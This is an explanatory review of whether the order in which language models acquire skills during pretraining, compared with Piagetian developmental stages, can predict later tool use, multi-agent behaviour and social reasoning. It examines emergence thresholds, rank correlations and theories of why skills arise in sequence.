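# Whether capability stages seen in training predict tool use, multi-agent behaviour and social reasoning

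## What a capability stage is and what it means to predict from one

Large language models acquire different abilities at different points in training. A model can usually copy a word before it can translate one, and translate a word before it can solve an arithmetic problem with several steps. Researchers who test models repeatedly during training have found that the order looks similar from one model to the next. Some describe it as a sequence of developmental stages, like those psychologists have proposed for children.

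If the comparison holds, developers could run the short, inexpensive tests that mark a stage early on and use them to predict the behaviour that matters most. That behaviour comes later and costs more to observe: how a model operates software tools over many steps, how it acts alongside other models, and how well it judges what people believe and intend. Whether the early tests predict any of this depends on what "stage" and "predict" mean.

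### How developers train and test a language model

The first and longest phase of training is pretraining. Developers start with a neural network whose weights (its internal numbers) are random, feed it a very large collection of text, and adjust the weights to make it better at predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. As Trott explains in *How a model got its weights*, a good model that reads "I like my coffee with cream and" should give a high probability to "sugar". The loss measures error as the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.5 means a loss of about 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 means a loss of about 4.6. Developers average the loss over many tokens, and this average tends to fall during training.

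The average shows little about what the model has learned, because it combines grammar, word meaning, facts and arithmetic in one number. Researchers therefore give the same tasks to a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training, and record when the score on each task rises. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) did this with 91 short tasks, such as turning "run" into "running". The emergence point of a task is the first checkpoint at which the model's score passes a chosen threshold.

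That threshold can be absolute, meaning the same for every model (say, 80% correct), or relative, meaning a fraction of the model's own best score. A model that never gets beyond 10% passes a relative threshold of one half at 5%, when it can hardly do the task. Liu and colleagues found that skills emerged in a similar order across models under absolute thresholds, but the orders agreed much less under relative ones. Under either kind of threshold, the order of two skills can't be measured if both emerge between the same two checkpoints.

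Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Post-training then uses examples, human preferences or rewards to turn the base model into an assistant or an agent. An agent is a language model that acts over many steps by calling tools (e.g., a search engine or a program that runs code) and reading the results. The scaffold is the software that provides the tools, formats the model's actions and returns the results. Post-training and the scaffold both affect how a checkpoint's score relates to an agent's behaviour, and developers can change either one while the base model stays the same.

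### What psychologists require of a stage

The best-known stage theory, from the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget, has four stages in its most common form. In the sensorimotor stage, from birth to about two, infants know the world by acting on it and learn that hidden objects still exist. In the preoperational stage, from about two to seven, children can think about absent things, but appearances easily mislead them, and they may believe that a row of coins has more coins after someone spreads it out. In the concrete operational stage, from about seven to eleven, they reason systematically about actual objects and understand that rearranging things doesn't change their quantity. In the formal operational stage, from about eleven, they can reason about hypotheses and abstractions.

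A theory of stages requires more than a list of ages and achievements. Piaget's most important further condition was a fixed sequence. He allowed that children in New Guinea might reach a given understanding of geometry much earlier or later than children in Geneva, but held that the order had to be the same in both places. Winstanley (2022) explains in *Stages in Theory and Experiment. Fuzzy-Structuralism and Piagetian Stages* that no child can skip a stage on this theory because each stage is a prerequisite of the next.

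Piaget also held that a single mental structure underlies the skills of a stage, so a child who has acquired that structure should pass the various tasks that depend on it at roughly the same time.

The change from one stage to the next should also be qualitative. Van der Maas and Molenaar (1992), in *Stagewise Cognitive Development*, compared such a change to the boiling of water, where a smooth rise in temperature produces an abrupt change of state. They listed signs of it in test data, including sudden spurts, scores that bunch at two levels with few in between, and unstable answers around the change. They excluded jumps that merely follow a jump in the cause. By that standard, a score that jumps when developers switch to a new kind of training text is not evidence of a stage.

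Children's performance fits these conditions badly. In the classic example, an experimenter takes two equal balls of clay and rolls one into a sausage. Most children know by about seven that the amount of clay is unchanged, but they typically do not accept that its weight is unchanged until nine or ten, or its volume until eleven or twelve. All three problems have the same logical form and, on Piaget's theory, require the same mental structure. He called this kind of delay between equivalent tasks horizontal décalage (French for a gap or lag), and Winstanley describes it as an anomaly for the stage theory. Piaget later proposed that some objects "resist" the child's reasoning more than others, but this does not explain how they resist it.

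Upbringing also affects the lags. In a 1975 comparison that Winstanley recounts, Inuit and Aboriginal Australian children, who came from hunting societies, acquired spatial concepts faster than Ebrié children, who came from a farming society in the Ivory Coast. The Ebrié children acquired conservation of quantity faster, though not on every measure. In 1984, Fischer and Bullock concluded from the evidence in *Cognitive Development In School-Age Children* that children do not develop in stages as traditionally defined. Their behaviour changes gradually and at different rates in different domains, and different children take different paths. Fischer and Bullock still accepted a weaker kind of structure, with orderly sequences within a single domain and a few periods of faster and broader reorganisation.

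Suppose a model passes three tests of a "planning stage". Using that result to predict how it will plan a long task with tools assumes that skills which look equivalent arrive together. That assumption was the part of stage theory that did worst with children, who can acquire such skills at different ages (décalage).

*The stage question in cognitive-developmental theory* (Brainerd, 1978) distinguishes stages that describe behaviour from stages that explain it. To explain behaviour, a theorist must name a cause and say how to measure it separately from the behaviour. Otherwise the explanation is circular. In Brainerd's example, a mother asks why her son sucks his thumb and hears that he is in the oral stage, which tells her only that he sucks his thumb. Saying that a model cannot plan because it has not reached the planning stage is circular in the same way, unless someone can identify the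 stage without testing the model's planning.

Some researchers have dropped the idea of stages but still hold that some skills depend on others. In *The Philosophical Foundations of Growing AI Like a Child*, Luo, Li and Deng (2025) note that even theorists in Piaget's tradition have largely abandoned the word "stage", because studies disagreed about the ages at which abilities appear. Luo, Li and Deng still maintain that children build complex abilities on simple ones, and they suggest that language models are brittle because they lack the simple ones. Showing that one ability is a prerequisite for another takes different evidence from showing that abilities appear in a certain order.

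### How to test an order

The standard tool for testing an order is the Guttman scale, named after the social scientist Louis Guttman. A set of tasks forms such a scale if everyone who passes a harder task also passes all the easier ones, so you can work out which tasks someone passed from the number they passed. The invented results below show five models on four tasks, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.

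| Model | Copy a word | Form a plural | Translate a word | Solve a two-step sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| E | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Five models pass copying, four pass plurals, three pass translation and one passes the sum, which gives the order of difficulty. Only model C violates it, by translating without being able to form plurals. Since C passed two tasks, a perfect scale would have it pass the two easiest, copying and plurals. Two of its cells are therefore wrong. The coefficient of reproducibility is 1 minus the number of errors divided by the number of cells, here 1 − 2/20 = 0.90. (Another convention counts the fewest cells one would have to change to remove the violation. That is one cell, for a coefficient of 0.95.)

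A coefficient of 0.90 is weaker evidence of an order than it seems, because guessing the more common result for each task, without using the order, would get 5 + 4 + 3 + 4 = 16 of the 20 cells right, or 0.80. The scale reduces the errors from four to two. Statisticians therefore also report a coefficient of scalability, which here is 1 − 2/4 = 0.5. Tasks that nearly all models pass or nearly all fail raise reproducibility without providing much evidence of an order.

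The rows of such a table can also be successive checkpoints of one model, in which case the order is chronological. Researchers compare two models' orders with a rank correlation, usually Spearman's rho. For n tasks with no ties, rho = 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a task's positions in the two orders. Identical orders give 1, exactly reversed orders give −1, and unrelated orders give values near 0. If one model acquires four tasks in the order 1, 2, 3, 4 and another in the order 1, 3, 2, 4, two tasks have each moved by one place, so Σd² is 2 and rho is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8.

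Some orders need no testing because they follow from how the tasks are built. Brainerd calls these measurement sequences. Multiplication is repeated addition, so if a child seemed able to multiply but not add, we should conclude that one of the tests was faulty. He argued that many of Piaget's sequences were of this type, and the same caution applies to language models. Liu and colleagues built 38 of their tasks by chaining simpler ones. One asks for "run" as "RUNNING", which combines a change of verb form with capital letters. They state that these prerequisites are part of the task design, not a claim about what happens inside a model. Even so, some of the combined tasks emerged before one or both of their parts. In those cases, either a test was faulty or the model reached the answer in a way the designers had not considered.

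### Four claims about prediction

The claim that stages predict later abilities may mean that other models go through the stages in the same order, that a later skill requires an earlier one, that early scores predict how models will rank on a later task, or that an early score predicts what level a model will reach or when it will reach it. Any of these can be true while others are false.

Researchers can test whether an order recurs by giving the same tasks, with the same threshold, to models that differ in size, training text and design, and comparing the models' emergence points. The result depends partly on how broad the categories are. Fischer and Bullock describe two children at play, one of whom grasps the role of father first and the other the role of mother. Their sequences differ when described by specific role, but are identical when described as "one role, then two roles, then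 a relation between roles". A broad order such as "simple, then complex" is likely to recur almost anywhere, but it is little help in predicting any particular skill.

Showing that one thing is a prerequisite for another takes an experiment, because the order in which they appear doesn't establish that the second depends on the first. Trott gives an example from his work on ambiguous words such as "lamb", which means meat after "marinated" and an animal after "friendly". Certain attention heads (components through which a model draws on other words in the text) began to attend to the word that settles the meaning at about the time the model began to distinguish the meanings. To find out whether the heads mattered, he and a colleague disabled them at each checkpoint. Performance fell by more than when they disabled random heads, but the models kept some of the ability, particularly larger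 models, in which other heads performed a similar function.

An experiment of this kind shows what a model needs to use a skill. To find out what it needs to learn one, researchers would have to withhold the earlier skill during training, for instance by filtering the text, and see whether the later skill still appears. These requirements can differ. An agent with a calculator, for example, may manage without arithmetic that it would have needed to learn some other skill. Liu and colleagues also cite work that uses a weaker relation, in which two skills are linked if training on one reduces the amount of data needed to learn the other, so the later skill may benefit from the first without requiring it.

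Using an early test to predict how models will rank on a later task requires scores on both from many models, a high rank correlation between the two, and a check on models that were not used to choose the test. It does not require a causal explanation. The test should also predict the ranking better than a trivial baseline, such as ranking the models by training compute.

Forecasting a model's score is harder than forecasting its rank, because even a perfect ranking doesn't determine the scores. Suppose five models score 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 on an early test. In one family of models, the scores on the later task are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and in another they are 1, 5, 20, 60 and 90. Rho is 1 in both. A sixth model with an early score of 70 will probably come first in either family, but its expected later score is about 6 in the first and close to 100 in the second. Evidence for a forecast therefore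 consists of a predicted score and a margin of error, stated before the later test and preferably for a model beyond the range of those already measured. Forecasting when an ability will appear requires separate evidence. Piaget's theory fixed the order of the stages but explicitly left the ages open, and Liu and colleagues observed that the time at which a task emerges varies between models even where the order is regular.

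### Abilities that merely grow together

The main trap in predicting from a capability stage is that most abilities improve as developers use more computation in training. In an invented example, ten models, numbered 1 to 10, are each trained with twice the computation of the one before. Model k scores 41 + 4k percent at conjugating French verbs and 9k percent at adding long numbers, so the smallest model scores 45 and 9 percent and the largest 81 and 90 percent. We assume that neither ability relies on the other.

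Across the ten models, the two scores correlate perfectly, both in value and in rank. With a pass mark of 50%, models 1 and 2 pass neither task, models 3 to 5 pass verbs only, and models 6 to 10 pass both. These results form a perfect Guttman scale with a constant order, but they don't show that addition builds on verbs, because the order depends on the pass mark. At 80%, addition comes first, since model 9 passes only addition and model 10 passes both. Realistic noise would do little to expose the problem, because the correlation would still be around 0.96 if each score varied randomly and independently with a standard deviation of three points.

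If scores in French and addition correlate only because both rise with computation, the correlation would disappear among models that used the same amount of computation. It would also disappear if we subtracted from each score the value expected from computation alone and correlated what is left. Developers could test the link more decisively by removing French from the training text and checking whether addition gets worse.

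As long as developers keep building models the same way, the verb score still ranks them correctly on addition and predicts their addition scores. But suppose developers post-train model 4 on addition alone, raising its addition score from 36 to 85 while its verb score stays at 57. The rank correlation between verb and addition scores across the ten models falls only to 0.82, but the prediction for model 4 is now 49 points too low.

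## The order in which skills appear during pretraining

Researchers have looked for a common order in how models learn different things, from the word statistics that a model picks up in its first few billion tokens to the mathematics that schools teach up to about age fourteen. The order is most regular for word statistics, which least resemble what a developer would call a skill.

### Word statistics

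The simplest model, a unigram model, predicts a word only from how common it is. A bigram model also uses the word before, and a 5-gram model uses the four words before. After "I like my coffee with cream and", a unigram model would predict a common word such as "the", and a bigram model would predict whatever most often follows "and". A 5-gram model uses "coffee with cream and", so it could predict "sugar". Researchers calculate these n-gram probabilities by counting phrases in the training text.

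Early in training, a language model's predictions closely resemble those of an n-gram model, although it does not store counts of word sequences as an n-gram model does. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) describes a 2024 study in which Chang and colleagues followed five training runs of a small GPT-2 model. The models' probabilities first came to resemble word frequencies, then bigram probabilities, and so on up to at least 5-grams. Several other groups, including Choshen and colleagues in a 2022 study of how neural language models learn grammar, also found a close match with n-grams early in training.

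Michaelov and his co-authors repeated the analysis on 1,418 checkpoints of models with between 14 million and 12 billion parameters (adjustable weights). Some of these models used Mamba or RWKV instead of the transformer, the design behind most language models. The sequence was the same in every model. The researchers then used a regression to predict each model's log-probabilities from word frequency, 5-gram probability and the similarity in meaning between a word and its context. In the first phase, the coefficient of word frequency rose sharply from about zero. In the second, it fell while the coefficient of 5-gram probability rose, and in the third both began to level off. When the effect of word frequency peaked, the three quantities together explained 86 to 98% of the variance in the models' log-probabilities. After the earliest steps, they always explained at least half.

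The timing of the phases varied more than their order. Larger models generally went through the phases earlier than smaller ones in the Pythia family, but later in the GPT-2 family.

These phases are of little use for telling models apart. The 18 models that Michaelov and colleagues trained themselves went through all three, although each was trained on only about 2 billion tokens. Almost every checkpoint a developer would want to test is therefore already in the third phase, and the differences in skill that matter arise within it.

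Elgaar and Amiri (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, found a common sequence in the weights themselves. They trained Pythia models on the same text in four orders, one random and the others sorted by the age at which people typically learn the words, by word frequency or by the variety of verbs. They summarised each checkpoint with 14 statistics about its weights, then fitted a hidden Markov model, which assigned each checkpoint to one of five hidden states. The models passed through the same sequence of states whatever the order of the text, although the time they spent in each state differed. The order did affect test scores, with sorting by verb variety giving an advantage in accuracy. Much of that advantage disappeared in a small model when Elgaar and Amiri reversed the sorting. Since the states describe weights and not abilities, two models could pass through the same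 states and still acquire skills in different orders.

### The Implicit Curriculum Hypothesis

Researchers have to test skills directly to find the order in which they appear. In 2021, Leo Liu and colleagues tested RoBERTa, an older language model, and found that it acquired different kinds of knowledge, such as syntax and facts, at different rates. The 2026 study by Liu and colleagues, a different group, covers more skills and more models. Under its Implicit Curriculum Hypothesis, skills emerge in a stable order that is similar across models, and complex skills follow the simpler ones that make them up. The curriculum is "implicit" because nobody arranges the training text to teach one skill before another.

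The hypothesis has three parts. To state them, let t(τ, m) be the emergence point of task τ in model m.

- **Compositional ordering (H1).** If the researchers built task j out of task i, then t(i, m) ≤ t(j, m) in every model m. A part may emerge before the whole or at the same checkpoint, but not after it.
- **Cross-model stability (H2).** For any two models, the rank correlation ρ between their emergence points is significantly higher than chance.
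- **Representational alignment (H3).** Let vᵢ be a vector that summarises a model's internal activity on task i, and aᵢ the curve of its accuracy on that task over training. If vᵢ and vⱼ are similar, then the distance between the curves aᵢ and aⱼ is less than some positive number ε.

As written, the third part rules out almost nothing. Accuracy lies between 0 and 1, so the distance between two curves has an upper limit, and anyone can choose an ε above it. Liu and colleagues run a stricter test of whether they can use similar vectors to predict the learning curve of a held-out task.

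The researchers used models from four families that publish their checkpoints: OLMo-2 with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters, OLMo-3 with 7 billion, the LLM360 models Amber and Crystal with 7 billion each, and several Pythia models with from 410 million to 12 billion. Amber's training text was mainly natural language, while Crystal's leaned towards code. The researchers sampled about 20 checkpoints per model from the first trillion tokens of training, or from the first 300 billion for Pythia. They give the spacing as roughly 20 billion tokens, but 20 checkpoints spread evenly over a trillion tokens would be 50 billion apart. With 91 tasks and only about 20 possible emergence points, many tasks must share the same point.

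Of the 91 tasks, 53 are simple. In some, the model has to copy a string, form a plural, translate a word, name a country's capital, find a fact in a short passage or do arithmetic with up to three steps. Others come from a 1976 kit of psychological tests and include vocabulary questions and syllogisms. The other 38 are composites that chain simple operations. None of the tasks involves a tool, another agent or a person's mistaken belief. The task closest to social understanding is working out who "she" is in "Alice told Bob that she would be late". The order found in the study therefore applies to short questions with a single correct answer.

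### From a prompt to an emergence point

One composite task, for example, is to turn "run" into "RUNNING". At each checkpoint, the prompt contains a few solved examples followed by a new verb, and only an exact match counts as correct. With a threshold of 80%, the task emerges at the first checkpoint where the model gets at least 143 of the 178 verbs right.

Liu and colleagues measured the two parts of the composite task in the same way. To reach the threshold, a model must answer 144 of the 179 verbs correctly in the "-ing" task and 21 of the 26 letters in the capitals task. H1 predicts that both parts reach their thresholds no later than the composite. However, the composite requires a model to capitalise a whole word it has just formed, which isn't quite the same operation as turning "b" into "B", so a model could learn one before the other.

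Three of the logic tasks have only 12 questions each, with answers such as "true" or "false", and a model passes with 10 correct. A model guessing at random would pass about 2% of the time. Over 20 checkpoints, if its guesses were independent, it would have about a one-in-three chance of passing at least once, and the first pass would count as the emergence point. To guard against this, the researchers also repeated the analysis, requiring a model to stay above the threshold for three checkpoints in a row. The orders still agreed closely, so lucky guesses do not explain the main result.

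### How far the orders agree

Copying and simple pronoun questions emerged first in all the models. Changes of case came next, followed by changes of word form, then translation and other tasks that rely on knowledge. Harder tasks, many of them composites, came last. Across 45 pairs of models, the rank correlation between emergence points averaged 0.81 and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93.

Liu and colleagues report nine models in their text, which would make 36 pairs, but their main table of correlations includes a tenth, a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters. The average correlation changes little without it, to 0.82.

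The order in which skills appear in the 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model correlates more strongly with the order in a Pythia model of similar size (0.92) than with the order in the 13-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model (0.72). The lowest correlation in the table, 0.64, is between the largest OLMo-2 model and the smallest Pythia model. Amber and Crystal, which are the same size but were trained on very different text, reach 0.87. Models of similar size can therefore learn skills in similar orders even when their developers and data differ, but the order found in a small model may be a poorer guide to a much larger one. That would make it harder to use small models to predict how larger ones will develop.

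The agreement also depends on the definition of emergence. The table below gives the results for four alternative definitions, each based on 36 pairs.

| A task emerges when accuracy reaches | Mean ρ | Lowest ρ | Highest ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.860 | 0.597 | 0.955 |
| 80%, for three checkpoints in a row | 0.790 | 0.599 | 0.961 |
| Half of the model's own best score | 0.528 | 0.085 | 0.866 |
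| 80% of the model's own best score | 0.500 | 0.077 | 0.773 |

Under the two relative thresholds, skills appear in practically unrelated orders in the largest OLMo-2 model and the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model. Liu and colleagues attribute this drop in agreement to weak models, which can pass a relative threshold when they can hardly do the task. They suggest that models share the order in which computations become feasible. This is a reasonable defence of absolute thresholds, but the drop may have another cause that would make the headline figure less impressive.

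### Tasks that the models never learn

Some tasks never emerge under an absolute threshold. Liu and colleagues rank these tasks together at the end of the order, as if they had all emerged at 1,001 billion tokens. When two models fail to learn the same tasks, those tasks tie for last in both orders, which raises the correlation. Under a relative threshold this group almost disappears, because a model reaches a fraction of its own best score on any task it ever gets right.

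The effect can be large. Suppose two models both fail to learn the same 30 of 91 tasks. The other 61 take ranks 1 to 61, and the 30 failures each get rank 76.5, the average of ranks 62 to 91. If the two models learned the 61 tasks in unrelated orders, the expected correlation over all 91 would still be 0.69, because both rankings put the learned tasks before the failures. The table below repeats the calculation for other numbers of shared failures. Its last column shows how closely the orders of the learned tasks would have to agree to give an overall correlation of 0.81, assuming no ties among them.

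| Tasks that neither model learns | Overall ρ if the other tasks are in unrelated orders | ρ among the other tasks if overall ρ is 0.81 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.81 |
| 12 | 0.34 | 0.71 |
| 20 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| 30 | 0.69 | 0.39 |

Liu and colleagues do not state how many tasks each model failed to learn. For many pairs, the number is plausibly at least twelve, because twelve of the composite tasks require spelling a whole word backwards, and accuracy on such tasks was usually zero throughout training.

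Shared failures show that the same tasks are hard for both models, but they are not evidence about the order in which the models learn tasks. They could also explain part of the effect of size, because models of similar size are likely to fail at similar tasks. Recalculating each correlation using only the tasks that both models learn would show how much shared failures affect the results.

The reported significance levels are not conclusive. All 45 correlations have p-values below one in ten million, but these give the probability of a correlation that high if the two orders were unrelated. Hardly anyone would expect unrelated orders, because copying will be easier than three-step arithmetic for models trained on similar text. The usual calculation also treats the tasks as independent, although several involve the same translations in different letter cases.

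### Whether the parts come first

The evidence is weaker for H1 than for H2. In 54 of 76 cases, the composite skill emerged no earlier than either of its parts. In 19 cases it emerged before one of them, which Liu and colleagues call a weak inversion, and in 3 cases it emerged before both, which they call a strong inversion. They list only 38 composites and do not explain what the 76 cases are.

If a composite and its two parts emerged in random order without ties, the composite would come last, in the middle or first a third of the time each. The actual figures are 71%, 25% and 4%, which clearly favours parts before wholes. But two scoring rules inflate the 71%. Ties count as successes, and they are common with so few checkpoints. A composite that never emerges also counts as a success, since it cannot come before its parts. If the 76 cases include each composite twice, and the twelve backwards-spelling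 tasks never emerged, then 24 of the 54 successes come from those tasks. Without them, the rate would be 30 out of 52, or 58%.

All three strong inversions involve the task of giving the first letter. The simple version of this task uses sentences, so the answer for "the cat went up the tree" is "t". The composite tasks use single words, so the answer for "AFGHANISTAN", when the task is to give the first letter in lower case, is "a". Finding the first letter of a sentence may well be harder for a model than finding the first letter of a word. If so, the inversions come from a mismatch between the tests and don't show that a model can do a composite task without being able to do one of its parts.

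### Predicting a learning curve from other tasks

For H3, Liu and colleagues asked whether measuring a model's internal activity on a composite could replace testing the model throughout training. They used function vectors, which Todd and colleagues published in 2024. When a model reads a few solved examples, its internal activity represents the operation the examples share. Adding a vector derived from this activity to the model's activity on a new prompt can make it perform the operation without any examples.

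For the "RUNNING" task, the researchers took prompts that the model answered correctly and recorded its internal activity at the last token of each prompt. For the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model, they used the sixteenth layer. The average of these recordings is the task's function vector. They did the same for the other tasks and scaled every vector to length 1.

They then measured the similarity of each pair of tasks as K(vᵢ, vⱼ) = exp(−‖vᵢ − vⱼ‖²/2σ²), which equals 1 for identical vectors and falls as they move apart, at a rate set by σ. Kernel ridge regression uses these similarities to predict accuracy on the "RUNNING" task at any point in training, as a weighted sum of the other tasks' accuracies at that point. The weights are w = (K + λI)⁻¹k, where K is the table of similarities among the other tasks, k is the list of their similarities to the "RUNNING" task, I is the identity matrix,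 and λ is a small number that keeps the weights from becoming extreme.

In an invented example, putting plurals in capitals has a similarity of 0.9 to the "RUNNING" task, translating from French has a similarity of 0.6 to it, and these two tasks have a similarity of 0.5 to each other. With λ close to zero, their weights are 0.8 and 0.2. If the model scores 70% on plurals in capitals and 20% on translation at some checkpoint, the prediction for "RUNNING" is 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 20 = 60%. The weights stay the same throughout training, and only the scores on the other tasks change.

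Liu and colleagues repeated this for 26 composites, leaving out one at a time. The average R² ranged from 0.68 to 0.84 across models, and typical errors were between 7 and 20 percentage points. One of the best predictions was for translating French words into English in capital letters, with an R² of 0.99 and an average error of under 2 points. The same task from English into French had an R² of 0.51.

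The method cannot forecast accuracy later in training, because predicting a task's accuracy at 500 billion tokens requires the other tasks' accuracies at 500 billion tokens. It also needs prompts that the model answers correctly, so the model must already be able to do the task at the checkpoint that supplies the vector. A developer could use the method to reconstruct the history of a skill that a model has, but not to find out whether a model will acquire a skill it lacks.

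The tasks left out also had close relatives among those left in. For the "RUNNING" task, these include the same verb forms in lower case and plurals in capitals. When the researchers used only simple tasks to make the predictions, average errors rose in every model, to between 19 and 32 points. R² changed less, and improved in two models, because they calculated it as a squared correlation, which depends on the shape of a curve and not its height. A predicted curve that was always half the true one would have an R² of 1. Most learning curves rise, so most correlate with each other to some extent. Liu and colleagues do not compare their method with a simple baseline, such as the average curve of the other composites, so it is hard to say how much the function vectors contribute.

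### The order of school mathematics

Liu and colleagues chose their own tasks and decided which depended on which. *MathCAMPS* (Mishra, Poesia and colleagues, 2024) used an existing order from the Common Core, the school mathematics curriculum in 41 US states, which lists the skills children should learn in each grade. In kindergarten, for example, children compare two written numbers between 1 and 10, and in eighth grade they solve pairs of linear equations. The researchers turned 44 of these skills, about a fifth of the curriculum up to eighth grade, into test questions. They left out skills such as explaining a pattern or reasoning about a drawing.

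A program generates each problem in symbols and calculates the answer. GPT-4 rewrites the problem as a short story, then translates the story back into symbols without seeing the original. The researchers discard the question if the new version has a different answer. They checked 215 of the remaining questions by hand and judged 210 faithful to the original problem.

Mishra and her co-authors then tested checkpoints from the training of Pythia and later OLMo models. Ai2, which develops OLMo, reports in *Watching an LLM learn math skills* (2025) that the skills tend to appear in an order that correlates with the order in which schools teach them, with simple arithmetic before algebra, even though the models see most of their training text in a jumbled order. Ai2 gives no coefficient, so this finding can't be compared directly with the 0.81 of Liu and colleagues.

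The 2024 scores of 23 finished models offer an indirect comparison. Their average accuracy was 87% on kindergarten questions, about the same or slightly higher for the next three grades, then 70%, 59%, 78%, 57% and 38% for grades four to eight. The rank correlation between grade and difficulty is 0.88. Sixth grade is a clear exception, since the models scored higher on its questions than on those for fourth or fifth grade.

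Individual models also departed from the order in different ways. Claude 3 Haiku and Mixtral 8x22B both scored 84% overall, but Haiku did better on fourth-grade questions (87% against 79%) and Mixtral did better on eighth-grade questions (61% against 51%). A model's overall score therefore doesn't show which skills it has, whereas on a perfect Guttman scale it would.

A correlation with the school curriculum is also weaker evidence of human-like development than it may seem. Schools teach arithmetic before equations because solving equations involves arithmetic, so part of the order is built into the tasks, which Brainerd called a measurement sequence. School problems also tend to get longer and involve larger numbers from grade to grade, so any learner that found short problems easier than long ones would follow the curriculum to some extent.

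After a model solved a problem, Mishra and colleagues also asked a follow-up question that changed one of the numbers or added a piece of information. Even strong models sometimes failed these. A model can therefore pass the threshold for a skill on single questions before it can use that skill reliably in a conversation, where each answer depends on the one before.

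## Why skills might arise in an order, and what would change it

Different models learn skills in a somewhat similar order, but that similarity doesn't explain the order. The cause matters most for skills that nobody has tested. Researchers have proposed two kinds of explanation. One is that models learn skills in order of how often the training text requires them, in which case developers can change the order by changing the text. The other is that some skills depend on others, or are harder for a network to represent, in which case the order should stay the same if the text changes.

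### Common skills first

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, assume that predicting text requires a very large number of separate facts and skills, which they call quanta. A network has either learned a quantum or not, and it learns the most useful ones first. In the simplest version of the theory, usefulness means frequency of use. If we number the quanta from the most to the least used, the probability that a randomly chosen token relies on quantum k is

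pₖ = k^(−(α+1)) / ζ(α+1),

where α is a positive number and ζ(α+1) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is a power law, in which a few quanta are very common and a great many are rare.

Suppose the average loss on a token is b before the network learns the quantum it relies on, and a afterwards. Once the network has learned the first n quanta, its average loss is

Lₙ = a + (b − a) × (pₙ₊₁ + pₙ₊₂ + …).

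The sum in brackets is the share of tokens whose quantum is still missing. Replacing it with an integral gives approximately n^(−α) / (αζ(α+1)), so the part of the loss that training can still remove shrinks in proportion to n^(−α). With α = 0.4, doubling the number of quanta removes about 24% of that part. The network acquires each quantum all at once, but each affects only a small share of tokens, so the average loss falls smoothly even when individual skills improve suddenly.

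Michaud and colleagues also suggest that the time to learn a quantum is proportional to 1/pₖ. In an invented example, making French adjectives agree with their nouns helps with one in 1,000 tokens of web text, and closing brackets helps with one in 500 tokens of code. Neither skill helps with the other kind of text, and a model learns each skill after a million uses. Which skill it learns first then depends on how much of the training data is code.

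| Share of code | Tokens needed for French agreement | Tokens needed for closing brackets |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 billion | 2.5 billion |
| 33% | 1.5 billion | 1.5 billion |
| 50% | 2 billion | 1 billion |

The researchers tested the theory on a small network and 500 artificial subtasks. In each subtask, the network received 100 bits and had to compute whether the sum of three particular bits was odd or even. The subtasks' frequencies followed a power law, so some were much more common than others. The network learned them roughly in order of frequency, each after a period without progress, while the average loss fell smoothly. But every subtask involved three bits, so all were about equally hard, and little except frequency could affect the order in which the network learned them.

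The evidence from language models is weaker. In the Pythia family, the loss on most tokens fell at several model sizes rather than at just one. Michaud and colleagues interpret this as several quanta contributing to the same prediction, but concede that a smooth underlying process might be a simpler explanation. They also grouped 10,000 tokens by the weights that the smallest Pythia model appeared to use for them. On a logarithmic plot, group sizes fell with a slope of −1.24. The theory predicted −1.08, and they put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more.

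*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the quantization model usually underestimates how quickly the loss falls with training steps. The paper compares it with a "Domino" model, in which the loss falls as fast with training steps as with parameters. That would require the number of learned skills to grow in proportion to training time, so rare skills would not take ever longer to learn. The paper does not claim that the Domino model fully describes real training either.

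If frequency sets the order, developers could forecast when an untested skill will appear by estimating how often it would help to predict the training text, as Michaud and colleagues propose. This is feasible for French adjectives, but much harder for a skill such as recognising that a colleague is mistaken. Training for longer may not help with a skill that rarely helps to predict the text. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) extends the theory to repeated training on the same text, and assumes that further passes add no new rare skills.

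### Simple solutions first

Frequency cannot explain why a model would learn one of two equally common skills first. In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025) offer an explanation based on a solution's complexity, which they measure as the smallest number of units that can express the solution. Depending on the type of network, a unit is a neuron, an attention head or a convolutional kernel (a small filter used mainly on images).

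Training adjusts the weights in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. It slows down near a saddle point, where the loss is almost flat but can still fall if the weights move in certain directions. Zhang and colleagues prove that any solution at which a small network would stop learning also exists in larger networks of the same design, for example with an extra unit switched off. In the larger network, that solution is often a saddle point, because adjusting the extra unit can reduce the loss further.

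They also prove that two units with identical weights receive identical updates and stay identical, so the network keeps behaving as if it had one unit fewer. When training starts from very small weights, the network can therefore approach the best one-unit solution, stop improving for a while, then move towards the best two-unit solution, and so on.

This requires something to keep the units from all developing at once. In a two-layer linear network, differences in the strength of patterns in the training data do this. Each pattern linking inputs to outputs initially grows in proportion to e^(st), where s is its strength in the data and t is time. Suppose two patterns with strengths of 2 and 1 both start at a size of 0.001. When the stronger pattern reaches 1, the weaker has reached only 0.03. If their strengths were equal, they would grow together and the intermediate stage would disappear,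 as it did in the researchers' simulations.

In a simplified attention layer, differences in starting weights can instead cause heads to develop at different times, because larger heads grow disproportionately fast. In the simplest case, where a head of size v grows at the rate v², a head that starts at 0.001 reaches 1 when a head that started at 0.0008 has reached only 0.004. Stages can therefore occur even if all the patterns are equally strong. Larger starting weights make the stages less distinct, and adding heads shortens the pauses between them.

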